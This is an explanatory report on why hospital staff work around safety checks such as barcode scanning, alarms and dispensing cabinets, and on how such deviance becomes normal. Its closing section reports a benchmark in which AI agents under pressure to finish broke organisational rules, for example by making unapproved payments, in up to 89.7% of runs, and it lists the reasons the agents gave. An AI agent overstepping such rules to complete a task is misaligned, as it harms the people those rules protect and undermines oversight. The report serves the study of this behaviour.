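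Hospitals can also review overrides afterwards. The five-hospital group with the 0.78% rate built a dashboard that separates overrides with a matching order from those without one, and gave nurses an end-of-shift checklist. The dashboard would have flagged the vecuronium, since nobody had ordered it, but only after Murphey had received it.

Omnicell is developing a dispensing cabinet, the Titan XT, that would alert nurses to drugs with similar names and to risky overrides. The company says the cabinet will put the most useful alerts first and cut redundant ones. Those changes would matter more than the number of alerts, since Vaught dismissed two messages at the cabinet before she took out the vial.

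## What the hospital cases share and where they differ

A nurse who overrides a dispensing cabinet and a nurse who lets a monitor alarm ring both bypass a safeguard, but they face different burdens and risks. The table compares the hospital cases.

| | What does obeying cost each time? | How often is the safeguard right when it objects? | Can the clinician see the danger? | Is there a permitted exception? | Who learns of the bypass? |
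|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode scanning | Seconds, or moving a cart and waking a patient | Not measured | Partly, by reading the label and wristband | Sometimes, such as one Dutch hospital's procedure for sleeping patients | The log shows overrides but not copied barcodes |
| Bedside checks on the Australian wards | Fetching and cleaning a cart, or finding a doctor | Not measured | Not if the order has changed since the nurse last looked | None reported | Colleagues, informally |
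| Order-entry warnings | Seconds, or a phone call for the warning that blocked orders | Often wrong; reviewers accepted 29% to 68% of overrides | Often, if the doctor knows the patient | Two for the warning that blocked orders; doctors can simply dismiss most others | The log |
| Monitor alarms | A walk to the patient's room | 11% of six serious types were true in San Francisco | Yes, after reaching the patient | Changing the patient's limits, often with a doctor's order | Usually nobody |
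| Dispensing cabinets | A wait of ten minutes to two hours at four hospitals | Not measured | A wrong vial, by reading it; an interaction, often not | Yes, for urgent drugs | The log, though a shared login names the wrong nurse |

In every case, the safety step takes the clinician's time whenever it comes up, but it benefits only the occasional patient whose drug was wrong or whose heart had really stopped. The time ranges from a few seconds for a warning to two hours for the pharmacy.

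Researchers have measured accuracy only for alarms and order-entry warnings, because they can replay an alarm or reread a patient's chart. Accuracy also means something different for each safeguard. An alarm for a stopped heart is correct if the heart stopped. A dispensing cabinet blocks every drug that a pharmacist has not approved, so in a sense it is never wrong, even when the drug is harmless and the patient needs it now. False alarms are therefore a good explanation for ignored monitors and dismissed warnings but a poor one for cabinet overrides, because the cabinet's block is usually correct but badly timed.

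Bypassing a safeguard is more dangerous when the safeguard provides information the clinician lacks. A nurse who silences an alarm after looking at the patient has more information than the monitor provides, but a nurse who overrides a dispensing cabinet misses the pharmacist's check for drug interactions.

Most workarounds, unlike overrides, leave no record. In their 2013 review, Debono and colleagues cite research in which nurses who met an obstacle asked colleagues they were close to for help, instead of the people best able to fix it, because they wanted to protect their reputation for competence. The obstacle then stays in place for the next nurse. Patients may also notice that nobody scanned their wristband, unless they are sedated or asleep. Wiig et al., in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, argue that hospitals should treat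 such signals from patients and families as critical to safety.

### Which driver dominates in each case

Three explanations for bypassing a safeguard recur in these cases: it fits the work badly, the clinician is short of time, or the clinician believes the patient is better off without it.

The best evidence for poor fit comes from the Norwegian hospital, where three quarters of the unscanned drugs had no barcode. Poor fit was probably the main cause in the five American hospitals too, but the evidence is weaker because Koppel and colleagues did not measure which causes mattered most. Poor fit is also the main problem with alarms and order-entry warnings, and for these, researchers could check recordings and charts instead of relying on what staff told them.

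The strongest evidence for time pressure as a cause of workarounds comes from the four Dutch hospitals, where nurses used workarounds for 45% of doses on the better-staffed shifts and 85% on the others. But even if staffing explained the whole difference, staffing every shift like the better ones would have cut the overall share from 63% to 45%, leaving about seven in ten of the workarounds. Staffing can explain much of the variation between shifts, but something else must explain why workarounds were so common on the better-staffed ones.

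Doctors short of time may also skip checks in ways that a log of dismissed warnings would not record. *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* describes an order-entry system that let junior doctors copy the previous day's prescription until 11 a.m. When the emergency room was full, they copied prescriptions and released them without checking, sometimes before seeing the patient. They planned to correct the prescriptions later but never did, so some patients received unnecessary drugs and others missed drugs they needed.

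Cabinet overrides are harder to classify. The usual explanation is the wait for the pharmacy, and in one emergency department nearly three quarters of overridden drugs reached the patient sooner. But even a nurse with nothing else to do would have to wait, so the problem is as much one of fit as of workload. At Vanderbilt, Vaught used the override after searching for a brand name in a cabinet that listed generic names, which is poor fit whether or not there were also cabinet delays that month.

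Concern for the patient looks like the leading motive only on the Australian wards, and the evidence for it is mostly the nurses' own explanations. Clinicians can sincerely believe a workaround helps the patient and still overlook a danger. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, describes a technician in a neonatal unit who tore the fingertip off one glove before drawing blood. She said she could not feel the vein through the latex and did not want to stick the baby repeatedly. The benefit was immediate, but any infection would have appeared later. Her supervisor had to confront her three times before she stopped.

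The drivers also reinforce one another. If a clumsy scanner adds 20 seconds to each drug, a nurse with four patients on ten drugs each loses about 13 minutes a round. A nurse with seven such patients loses about 23 minutes, and can truthfully say that the scanner is delaying the last patients' drugs.

### Evidence from other hospitals

Debono and colleagues' 2013 review allows a rough ranking of the causes of workarounds across many hospitals, by the number of studies it cites for each. It cites 27 studies for a mismatch between new technology or policies and existing work, 17 for heavy workloads, lack of time or attempts to be more efficient, and nine for the wish to get care to patients promptly.

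The ranking of causes is not very secure. The review separately cites 13 studies for thin staffing and pressure to produce more. Adding these brings time pressure to 24 different studies, close to the 27 for poor fit. Much of the research was also about new technology, so researchers were likely to find poor fit. The counts measure how many research teams reported a cause, which may have little to do with how many bypasses it produced.

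Some causes in the review fit none of the three drivers. Nurses who could not understand an order asked other nurses, clerks or pharmacists what it meant, or decided for themselves, because they feared how the doctor would react to a phone call. A better scanner or an extra nurse would not remove that fear.

In *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, Waterson, Robertson and colleagues (2015) describe a survey published by Alper and colleagues in 2012. Nurses at two American children's hospitals rated, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("a great deal"), how far they found themselves having to break protocol when matching the drug to the patient's record, checking the patient's identity and documenting the dose. They answered once for routine work and once for emergencies.

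Nurses reported more departures from procedure in emergencies than in routine work, and more at the identity check than at the other steps. The two hospitals did not differ significantly, but the types of unit did. In routine work, units differed only at the identity check, where nurses on the units for cancer, blood disorders and transplants reported the most departures. In emergencies, units differed at all three steps, and nurses on the general medical and surgical units did not report the most at any of them.

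Children often stay on the cancer and transplant units for weeks or months. Waterson and colleagues suggest that nurses who know their patients see less need for the check, which fits the earlier finding that nurses skip identity checks more often on long-term wards. Familiarity resembles poor fit because in both cases the rule seems meant for other patients. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, also cites research linking violations to staff beliefs about whether a rule applies to their own work.

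The emergency result is consistent with time pressure, but nurses may also believe that speed is better for the patient in an emergency, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Its wording may also have lowered the scores, because a nurse who skips the check by choice rather than necessity could honestly answer 0. Results from two well-regarded children's hospitals can't show that hospital management makes no difference.

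### How a departure becomes normal

The three drivers explain why someone skips a check on a given day, but not how a whole ward comes to skip it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general mechanism. He pictured work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

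Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push the work toward the safety boundary. Because no procedure covers every detail, staff vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Variations that save effort are more likely to last, so the work moves toward the boundary without anyone deciding that it should.

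A neonatal nurse told Banja about a workaround at a dispensing cabinet. Newborns often need only part of a vial. To prevent theft, a second nurse had to come to the cabinet, watch the first nurse discard the rest and enter her own password. The nurses disliked interrupting one another when they were busy, and they resented the suggestion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords and each nurse entered both. This saved the second nurse a trip each time, and the cabinet presumably still recorded that two nurses were present.

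Hospitals rely on several overlapping defences, and Rasmussen argues that this hides drift, because breaking one defence has no immediate visible effect. The danger of skipping a check depends on whether other people are keeping up theirs. Banja was an expert witness in a case where an anaesthetist switched off a ventilator so that the surgeon could take an X-ray, and it stayed off. Alarms should have caught the mistake, but someone had suspended them indefinitely, possibly because the staff found the beeping annoying. The patient never recovered and later died.

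Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money in their own area, and none could see the combined effect. He adds that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and that this person is likely to be punished. Vaught's defence similarly argued that nurses at Vanderbilt overrode the cabinets every day, but this is still disputed.

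The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" from her study of NASA's 1986 *Challenger* disaster. According to Banja, NASA had known about failures in the seals of the booster rockets for at least five years. ASHRM's *Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare* (2021), a tip sheet from an American association of hospital risk managers, quotes Vaughan's definition, in which people grow so used to a deviation "that they don't consider it as deviant", even though it goes far beyond their own basic safety rules. Banja sees the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. Debris had come off the fuel tank on every flight, and as the shuttles kept returning safely, engineers rated the risk lower and lower.

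Rasmussen's theory describes behaviour that moves toward a limit, while Vaughan's describes people who no longer recognise the limit. The Australian nurses who called their workarounds "naughty" may have moved toward the limit, but they had not reached the state Vaughan describes, because they still knew they were breaking rules. The 2013 review by Debono and colleagues mentions clinicians who had reached it, as they did not realise that their normal practice was a workaround.

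Banja explains that rule-breaking becomes normal when newcomers see senior colleagues do it, the group rewards those who join in, and everyone finds reasons why it is acceptable. A doctor told him that, as a medical student, he had watched a surgeon twice touch an instrument to his own face mask and carry on operating. A nurse told the student that it was no big deal, because they would load the patient with antibiotics. The patient recovered, which must have made the explanation more convincing. Colleagues who disapprove often keep quiet. In a study of more than 1,700 health professionals that Banja cites, most found it difficult to impossible to confront people about problems such as rule-breaking.

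Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006) applied Rasmussen's theory to medicine in *Violations and migrations in health care*. In their three-phase model, a violation appears, becomes a stable habit, and may then die away or cause harm. Drift can therefore reverse, and a violation can persist on a ward for a long time. They also point out that frequent violations can be a sign of a safe system, because a system must have safeguards before people can bypass them.

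There is little direct evidence of drift in hospitals, because most researchers observed each ward only briefly. The closest is the decline in scanning on the London wards, though the pandemic may explain part of it. The effect of the warfarin warning in Philadelphia also faded. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's theory into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift he described. This makes his proposed mechanism more credible, but it is not evidence about any real ward.

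### Why experience makes a skipped check seem safe

Suppose that skipping a check harms a patient once in 5,000 times, and a nurse skips it ten times a week. In 50 working weeks she skips it 500 times, so she can expect to harm a patient about once in ten years. Her chance of harming no one is about 90% in any one year and still 37% over ten years (0.9998 to the power of 5,000). If each skip saves a minute, she gains about eight hours a year.

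After three years and 1,500 skips without harm, she could say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 500, which is ten times the true risk.

If 400 nurses in the hospital do the same, together they skip the check 200,000 times a year and harm about 40 patients. Doing the check every time would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the working year of two nurses, which seems reasonable for preventing 40 injuries. Unlike an individual nurse, the hospital can see this, but only if it has a record of the skipped checks. If the log shows 200,000 successful scans of copied barcodes, the 40 injuries will look unrelated.

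The risk also depends on what other people do. The figure of 1 in 5,000 could arise if one drug in 100 in the patients' drawers is wrong, the nurse misses one wrong drug in ten when she reads the label, and one in five of the drugs she misses harms the patient. If the colleagues who fill the drawers begin to hurry and one drug in 20 is wrong, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. The nurse can then expect to harm someone every two years instead of every ten, although she is doing nothing differently and has no way of noticing the change.

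Debono and colleagues describe two studies in which health workers disapproved of anything presented as a violation, whatever happened to the patient, but judged an improvisation by its result and accepted it if the patient did well. In the first example, 4,999 of every 5,000 skipped checks do the patient no harm, so a ward that sees the shortcut as an improvisation will almost always approve of it.

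Banja recommends the writer Marc Gerstein's method of considering how bad an accident would be as well as how unlikely it is, as people do when they insure their homes. This is sensible for checks that prevent serious injuries. Applied to every check, it would justify any precaution, no matter how long it took, against a terrible event, and the nurse's other patients would wait longer for their drugs.

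### Bypasses that involve no drift

Drift does not explain all of the hospital cases. A nurse can't scan a missing or unreadable barcode, so even on her first day she would have to give the drug without a scan. In the Norwegian hospital, bedside habits can explain at most the quarter of unscanned drugs that had a barcode. Some of the missing labels may still reflect drift at an earlier step, because nurses were supposed to label those drugs when they filled the drawers.

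A doctor who dismisses a warning because the patient needs both drugs has not drifted either, since the decision would be as sound the first time as the fiftieth. The nurses who respond slowly to a child whose sensor keeps slipping are harder to classify. Like the shuttle engineers, they are acting on experience, but their experience is better evidence. A nurse can check the child after each alarm and learn whether it was false, whereas engineers can't be sure how close a shuttle came to disaster when it returns safely. However, the nurse still learns little about real alarms, which are rare.

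An obstacle can also start a habit. If many drugs on a ward have no barcode, nurses get used to giving drugs without scanning, and some may continue after the pharmacy starts labelling everything. A hospital could test for this by labelling every drug and tracking the scanning rate. Bypasses caused only by missing barcodes should stop almost at once, while habitual ones would take longer to fade.

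## When a workaround shows that the rule is wrong

When staff bypass a safeguard, a hospital can try to change their behavior or the safeguard itself. If it retrains nurses when the problem is a cart that does not fit through the door, the workaround will come back. Relaxing a sound rule because everyone ignores it removes a check that patients need. Specialists in patient safety disagree about which mistake is the bigger worry.

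### Hazard, symptom or source of safety

ECRI and ISMP publish a yearly list of the dangers that health care organisations should deal with first. ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2024* (2024) ranks workarounds with barcode scanning second, behind the difficulties of newly trained clinicians starting work. Experts at the two organisations ordered the list by judging, among other things, how severe, common and hard to detect each danger was, so the ranking is an opinion and not a count of injuries. Hospitals sent the organisations 4,446 reports about medication technology in 2019, and 66% of these concerned scanning. That share covers every kind of scanning problem, and nurses probably use scanners more often than any other medication technology, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous workarounds are.

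ECRI thinks workarounds may mean that nurses lack training or don't see the value of scanning, but they may also mean that a hospital has set up its devices badly.

Koppel and colleagues put more weight on bad design. They think a workaround can help a patient, harm one or make no difference, and they doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones will reduce workarounds. They believe that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. Where a hospital can't make it easier, they recommend explaining the reasons for the policy and coaching staff instead of punishing them.

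A third school, called Safety-II, treats adaptation as a source of safety. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel named it to contrast it with the traditional approach, Safety-I. In Safety-I, a system is safe if few things go wrong, so investigators look for failures and are suspicious of any departure from procedure. In Safety-II, a system is safe if things go right under changing conditions, which they usually do because people adjust their work to circumstances. Supporters of Safety-II distinguish "work-as-imagined", the job as the people who wrote the procedure picture it, from "work-as-done", the job as people actually do it.

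Debono and colleagues lean towards Safety-II. They call workarounds inevitable and think it is indefensible to claim that workarounds are always harmful. They also suspect that hospitals favour Safety-I more because of regulators and risk managers than because of evidence. But they don't accept every workaround, since their traffic-light scheme includes policies that nobody may bypass. There is also little evidence for Safety-II in this area, since the studies in their 2013 review had not measured any benefit to patients.

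Two incidents in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) illustrate each side's position. In the first, a doctor ordered lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, and the pharmacy entered it as lamivudine, an antiviral. A nurse verified the order, and the drug passed the checks at the dispensing cabinet and the bedside. A doctor noticed the mistake while reading the patient's list of drugs. In the second, a patient needed chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, and the pharmacy sent chlordiazepoxide, a sedative. The scanner warned of a wrong drug, but the nurse looked at the name, thought it was correct and overrode the warning.

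The first error got through because someone followed the procedure, and the second because someone trusted their own judgement over it. The positions differ most on what a hospital should assume about a workaround it has just discovered and knows little about. ECRI's advice implies that the hospital should assume the workaround is dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Koppel and colleagues would look for a fault in the equipment or in how the work is organised, and a follower of Safety-II would first ask what the staff are achieving by it.

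### What nurses did about 194 failures

Supporters of Safety-II also see workarounds as a chance for hospitals to learn. Hospitals can learn from them only if someone who can change the process finds out about the obstacle. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied how often this happens. They drew on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine American hospitals and on interviews with 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing.

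The observers recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's drugs for a whole shift. The other 166 were what the researchers call problems, in which something kept a nurse from doing a task as planned. Usually a drug, a piece of equipment or some information was missing.

In 93% of the problems, the nurse got what was needed, carried on and did nothing more. For example, a night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, with extra sets for her colleagues, which may have left the other unit short. Only 7% of the responses drew anyone's attention to the cause, even though the researchers counted a single phone call to the person responsible. *ISMP*, a PSQH article on turning quick fixes into lasting ones, describes a 2001 report by Tucker and others that also gives 7%, and adds that someone changed the system in only one instance.

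Nine of the ten nurses the researchers watched for an entire shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. Nurses lost 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented, which the researchers valued at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that nurses put all their energy into getting patients what they needed, and that "there's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

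Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses take personal responsibility for solving problems, hospitals staff units too tightly to leave time for anything else, and managers leave capable nurses to work on their own. In the interviews, 70% of the nurses said their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Seven of nine nurses felt gratified when they got round an obstacle. These quick fixes also used up time that nurses could have spent on the causes of the obstacles.

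The study has limits as evidence about safety rules. Most of the failures involved missing supplies or information, and a third of the observation hours came from one small hospital. Observers would also have missed a nurse who raised a problem at a meeting the following week. But nurses may report safety workarounds even less often than they report supply problems, because they have more reason to hide scanning a copied wristband than borrowing linen.

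Nurses' failure to report obstacles can't be the whole explanation, however. If each nurse who meets an obstacle has a 7% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one has done so is about 52% after ten occurrences and 97% after fifty (1 − 0.93^50). Nurses on the same ward influence one another, so the real figures would be lower, but a manager should eventually hear about a very common obstacle. Koppel and colleagues found that managers did hear about persistent workarounds, which staff often reported and hospital committees routinely discussed, and that manufacturers knew about many of them. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

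These findings weaken the claim that workarounds improve the system, though a quick fix may still help the patient. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend part of every shift on the ward, because managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were there. The two researchers also think hospitals should value the "noisy complainer" who fixes the problem and then tells the manager and the supply department.

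### Three questions to ask about a workaround

A hospital that does learn of a workaround has to decide what it means. Three questions can help:

1. Does the bypass still serve the purpose of the rule?
2. Do careful staff do it too?
3. Does it stop once the hospital removes the obstacle?

A hospital has to act at once when a workaround leaves patients without the protection the rule was meant to provide, whoever is to blame. If nurses are still protecting patients in another way, the hospital has time to find out why they are bypassing the rule.

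If careful staff also bypass the rule, the cause is probably the work rather than one person's attitude. This evidence is only suggestive, because a whole ward can gradually pick up the same unsafe habit. How hard the rule is to follow also matters. If staff can follow it only by working through their breaks, as on one strict Australian ward, the rule does not fit the staffing, even if some people manage it.

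Removing the obstacle is the best test of whether it caused the workaround. The hospital has to pay for the repair before it gets an answer, but it can start with one ward. A 2020 study by Tucker and others gives some support for asking about obstacles. According to Debono and colleagues' summary of the study, workarounds that get past a failure in the hospital's operations can lead to better results for patients, while those that avoid a process are associated with worse ones.

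The table applies the questions to three workarounds described earlier.

| | Wristband barcode missing | Cart left outside an isolation room | Copied barcode on a door frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still serves the purpose? | Yes, if the nurse identifies the patient another way | Partly, depending on the substitute check | No |
| Careful staff do it too? | Yes | Yes, on the Australian wards | Probably many do |
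| Stops when the obstacle goes? | Almost certainly | Untested, probably in part | Probably only in part |
| What needs to change | The rule needs an instruction for this case | The hospital has to reconcile two rules | The copies have to go, and the cart may need replacing |

Even a careful nurse can't follow a rule to scan the wristband if the patient has no valid barcode. Patients chew, soak and cut off their wristbands, and some never receive one. Koppel and colleagues also mention patients who wore a band from an earlier admission, or from another hospital in the same group, with a barcode that was no longer valid. A newborn's limbs may be too small and sensitive for a band, and a small child could choke on one.

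A nurse who can't scan a patient's wristband can still serve the rule's purpose by asking the patient's name and date of birth and comparing the answers with the record. She should also log an override so that the hospital can count these cases. Some substitutes are weaker. The Pennsylvania incident reports come with a description of nurses who typed in a patient's Social Security number instead of scanning a damaged band. This ties the record to the person in the bed only if the nurse reads the number off the patient's wrist rather than from a list.

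The scanning rule is sound but incomplete, because nurses need to know what to do when an urgent drug can't be scanned. Koppel and colleagues recommend a policy for this. ECRI is stricter about drugs and considers it unsafe to give one whose barcode will not scan. But it also advises hospitals to specify when and how nurses should report a failed barcode and who is responsible for dealing with it. Without such a procedure, the ban would leave nurses with no permitted way to give a drug that the patient needs.

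In isolation rooms, two safety rules conflict, and some of the nurses' substitute checks protected the patient better than others. Debono and colleagues saw nurses bring the patient's drug drawer out to the cart and clean the shelf afterwards. This let them see the live record while they prepared the drugs, but they had to check the patient's identity some other way.

The hospital should settle this conflict instead of leaving it to each nurse at the door. It could keep a cart or a scanner in each isolation room, or permit reading from the door for these patients. Even with equipment in the room, some nurses would probably still skip the bedside check, because nurses on these wards also left the cart behind when no one was in isolation.

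Another Pennsylvania incident shows how using a copied barcode can remove the warning that a nurse has the wrong patient. A nurse prepared one patient's drugs, walked into the wrong room and scanned the wristband of the patient there. The screen showed that this was the wrong patient, but she did not look at it, and the patient received three wrong drugs. If she had scanned a copy of the intended patient's barcode instead, the screen would have shown a match, so reading it would not have warned her.

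The behaviour of careful staff is most misleading in the case of copied patient barcodes. Koppel and colleagues found the copies in so many places that careful nurses must have used them too. But if everyone scans a copy on the door frame, that shows only that the procedure is slow or the cart is too wide, not that the patient's identity no longer needs checking. Some of the Dutch hospitals officially approved a similar practice, but approval would not help here, because the nurse still could not tell from the scan who was in the bed.

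A narrower cart would remove one reason for the copies of patients' barcodes, but scanning a copy on the door frame would still be quicker than reaching under a blanket for the wristband. The hospital therefore has to remove the copies as well as the obstacle. If it only removes the copies, nurses will override more often, though the overrides would at least be visible in the log.

### What happened when hospitals repaired the process

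Few researchers have published figures from before and after a repair. Koppel and colleagues do not report how far workarounds fell in their hospitals, but two other studies include such figures.

*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration* describes a hospital that began using machines to pack drugs in single doses, each with a barcode. Observers watched 1,490 doses before the change and 1,630 after it. Afterwards, nurses scanned 55.9% of the drugs. They scanned the patient's barcode for 13.6% of doses, up from 8.3%.

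Missing barcodes explained most of the unscanned drugs in the Norwegian hospital, but nurses at this hospital left about two in five drugs unscanned even after the new packaging was introduced, so something else was stopping them. Wristband scanning rose only slightly, which is unsurprising because the new packaging removed no obstacle to it. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have caused that small rise.

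The other repair combined equipment, training and feedback. Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025), in *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, set each nurse a goal of scanning both the wristband and the drug at least 95% of the time. From April 2024, the unit used staff meetings to explain why scanning is important, publicly posted each nurse's scan rate and introduced smartphones that could scan barcodes and open the patient's record.

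| Period in 2024 | Nurses who met the 95% goal |
|---|---|
| January, February, March | 58%, 33%, 50% |
| April, May | 52%, 48% |
| June, July, August | 67%, 68%, 67% |
| September | 83% |

The average share rose from 47% in the three months before the project to 71% in June to September. This is encouraging, but the monthly figures are volatile, since the share had already jumped from 33% to 50% between February and March, before the project began. The measure is also coarse, because it counts a nurse who improves from 94% to 95% as a success but not one who improves from 40% to 90%. As in the Boston alarm redesign, the unit changed several things at once, so the results cannot show whether the phones or the public posting mattered more. Thielges and colleagues did not report whether medication errors changed.

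It matters which of the changes worked, because phones make the rule easier to follow, while posting names makes missing the target more embarrassing. Feedback has had mixed results elsewhere. Praise seemed to help on one London ward, but comparing nurses with each other made matters worse in some studies.

No hospital in these studies has reported workarounds before and after hiring more nurses, so the Dutch comparison of shifts is still the best evidence on staffing.

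### Scanning targets and what they reward

The burn unit's 95% goal matches the best-known American target, set by the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that grades hospitals on safety. That target is demanding by older standards. In June 2004, nurses at 85 hospitals owned by one American company scanned 64% of wristbands and 86% of drug labels, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory.

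Leapfrog also looks at how hospitals use their systems. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) requires a hospital to have five kinds of decision support, such as warnings, and at least six of eight practices that prevent workarounds. Hospitals can have scanners without using them well. In an earlier survey described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Leapfrog*, 97.8% of reporting hospitals had scanning on at least one unit, but only 30% fully met the standard.

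The share later rose from 34.5% of responding hospitals in 2017 to 45% in 2018, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Leapfrog Group Analyzes Hospital Data on CPOE, Bar Code Medication Administration*. Among the hospitals that Leapfrog grades, it rose from 47% in 2018 to 93% by 2025 (Leapfrog Group, 2026).

Some of this rise may come from a change in the standard. The version that Becker's Hospital Review describes required seven kinds of decision support, and the 2026 version requires five. If Leapfrog dropped the other two before 2025, the standard became easier to meet. Still, nearly all the graded hospitals now meet a standard that fewer than half met in 2018, and so large a change is hard to explain without more scanning.

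Scanning rates don't show how many of the scans were of the band on the patient's wrist. Suppose nurses on a ward give 1,000 doses, scanning the patient's wristband for 850 and overriding the scan for the other 150, a rate of 85%. The ward could reach 95% by replacing damaged bands and scanning another 100 wrists, or by sticking copies of the bands on door frames and scanning those 100 times. Scanning the copies would protect nobody, and the hospital would lose 100 override records that might have shown which wristbands were failing. The measure of success in the Strom trial had a similar weakness.

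There is good evidence that staff adjust records to meet a target, though little of it measures scanning. One example is the Australian nurses who signed for early doses as if they had given them on schedule. Hospital staff told ECRI in its 2026 survey that scans made after the patient has taken the drug are hard to detect, and that compliance reports don't show what is happening. In the same survey, 76% of respondents said their hospitals fully reviewed figures such as scanning rates, but 53% said they fully acted against stand-in barcodes, which undermine what those rates are supposed to measure. None of these studies worked out how much of the rise in scanning rates comes from false scans.

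A hospital can find out whether a rule is wrong by comparing its logs with what happens on the ward. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory recommends that executives watch nurses give drugs as well as analysing every override, and that nurses have an easy way to tell the pharmacy when a barcode fails. Walking the ward can reveal workarounds that a 97% scanning rate doesn't show, such as barcodes taped to door frames.

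## AI agents whose task is blocked by a rule

Companies now use AI agents for office work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task without a person approving each step. It might pay invoices, clear old files or send messages to customers. As with a nurse at a cabinet that will not release a drug, sometimes the quickest or only way for an agent to finish is to break a rule. Several research teams have counted how often agents break the rule in these cases, and some have also recorded the reasons the agents gave.

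### Ninety-seven tasks that no agent can finish within the rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean internet company NAVER, is the test closest to the hospital cases. It is set in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a university and a regional health system, with staff, chat messages and 471 internal documents. In each of 97 scenarios, a well-meaning user gives the agent an ordinary task and leaves. One item in the task is off limits, such as a payment that lacks an approval or a customer who has asked for no more messages.

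The agent can do most of the task without touching that item. Everyone who could approve an exception is away until the run ends, and the agent has no way to send them a request. It can leave the task unfinished and report back, or break the rule and finish.

Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule appears only in a document that the task points to, and the work software shows whether the item falls under it. For example, the finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment screen shows that one is missing. In the second, the user states the same rule in the instruction. In the third, no rule forbids the action, so agents that don't take it are either too cautious or unable to do the work. Depending on the model, agents took the permitted action in 64% to 94% of these runs.

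The researchers also varied persistence, an agent's trained or instructed tendency to keep working until the task is complete. To increase persistence, they kept the agent software's standing instructions to finish, told the agent not to stop until the task was fully done, and reminded it to continue whenever it stopped early, up to six times. They labeled each reminder as not coming from the user.

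The tests covered 12 open models, which anyone can download and run, in 13,968 runs. A program checked what had happened to the protected item to decide whether the agent had broken the rule. What the agent wrote about its actions did not count.

### Rules in a document and rules from the user

| Where the rule stood | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
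| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence made agents break the rule more often whether the rule was in a document or came from the user, but its location mattered more. With persistence, agents broke a rule in a document about five times as often as the same rule from the user.

The averages combine two distinct groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. With persistence, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and the first six models produced 933 of the 1,016 violations. Size does not explain the split. Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B are similar in size, but with persistence Qwen broke document rules in 6.7% of runs and Gemma in 80.9%. Differences in training are a more likely cause, though the study did not test this.

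Training may also explain why the user's word carried more weight than the document. Developers train models to put the user's instructions above text in documents and tool output, because attackers can hide instructions in that text. In a second study, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out that a company's legitimate safety rules often appear in the same low-priority text.

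The document version is also harder because the agent has to connect a rule in one place with an item in another, whereas in the other version the user names both. Some of the gap could therefore come from agents that never made the connection.

### Violations after the rule was on display

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the agent's tools had displayed the rule before the agent first used any of the work software, so most of these violations did not come from missing the rule. Similarly, a nurse who scans a copied barcode has usually been taught to scan the wristband.

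Displaying a rule does not prove that it influenced what the agent did next. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a sample of transcripts, including 178 violations on tasks where the same agent had stopped when it ran without persistence. Of these violations, 98 involved a rule in a document, and in 87 of those the agent had written the rule down before it acted.

The table gives the reasons that agents stated in the 178 violations. Many gave more than one.

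| Stated reason | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| The user's goal | 83% |
| The opening instruction to finish | 42% |
| The reminder to continue | 37% |
| The emergency exception applied | 30% |
| The software allowed it | 23% |
| The approver was away | 20% |
| The software would block a wrong action | 20% |
| Harm would be small | 19% |

When the agents stopped without persisting, they cited the rule or the missing approval in 88% of runs and mentioned the user's goal in only 9%.

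The reasons agents give for breaking a rule are weak evidence of why they broke it, as are the reasons nurses give for a workaround afterwards. But here the researchers had changed only the pressure to finish, and violations rose, which fits the reasons about finishing. Two of the other reasons also appear in hospitals. Some clinicians assume they are allowed to use any button the software offers, and some nurses stopped reading labels because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake.

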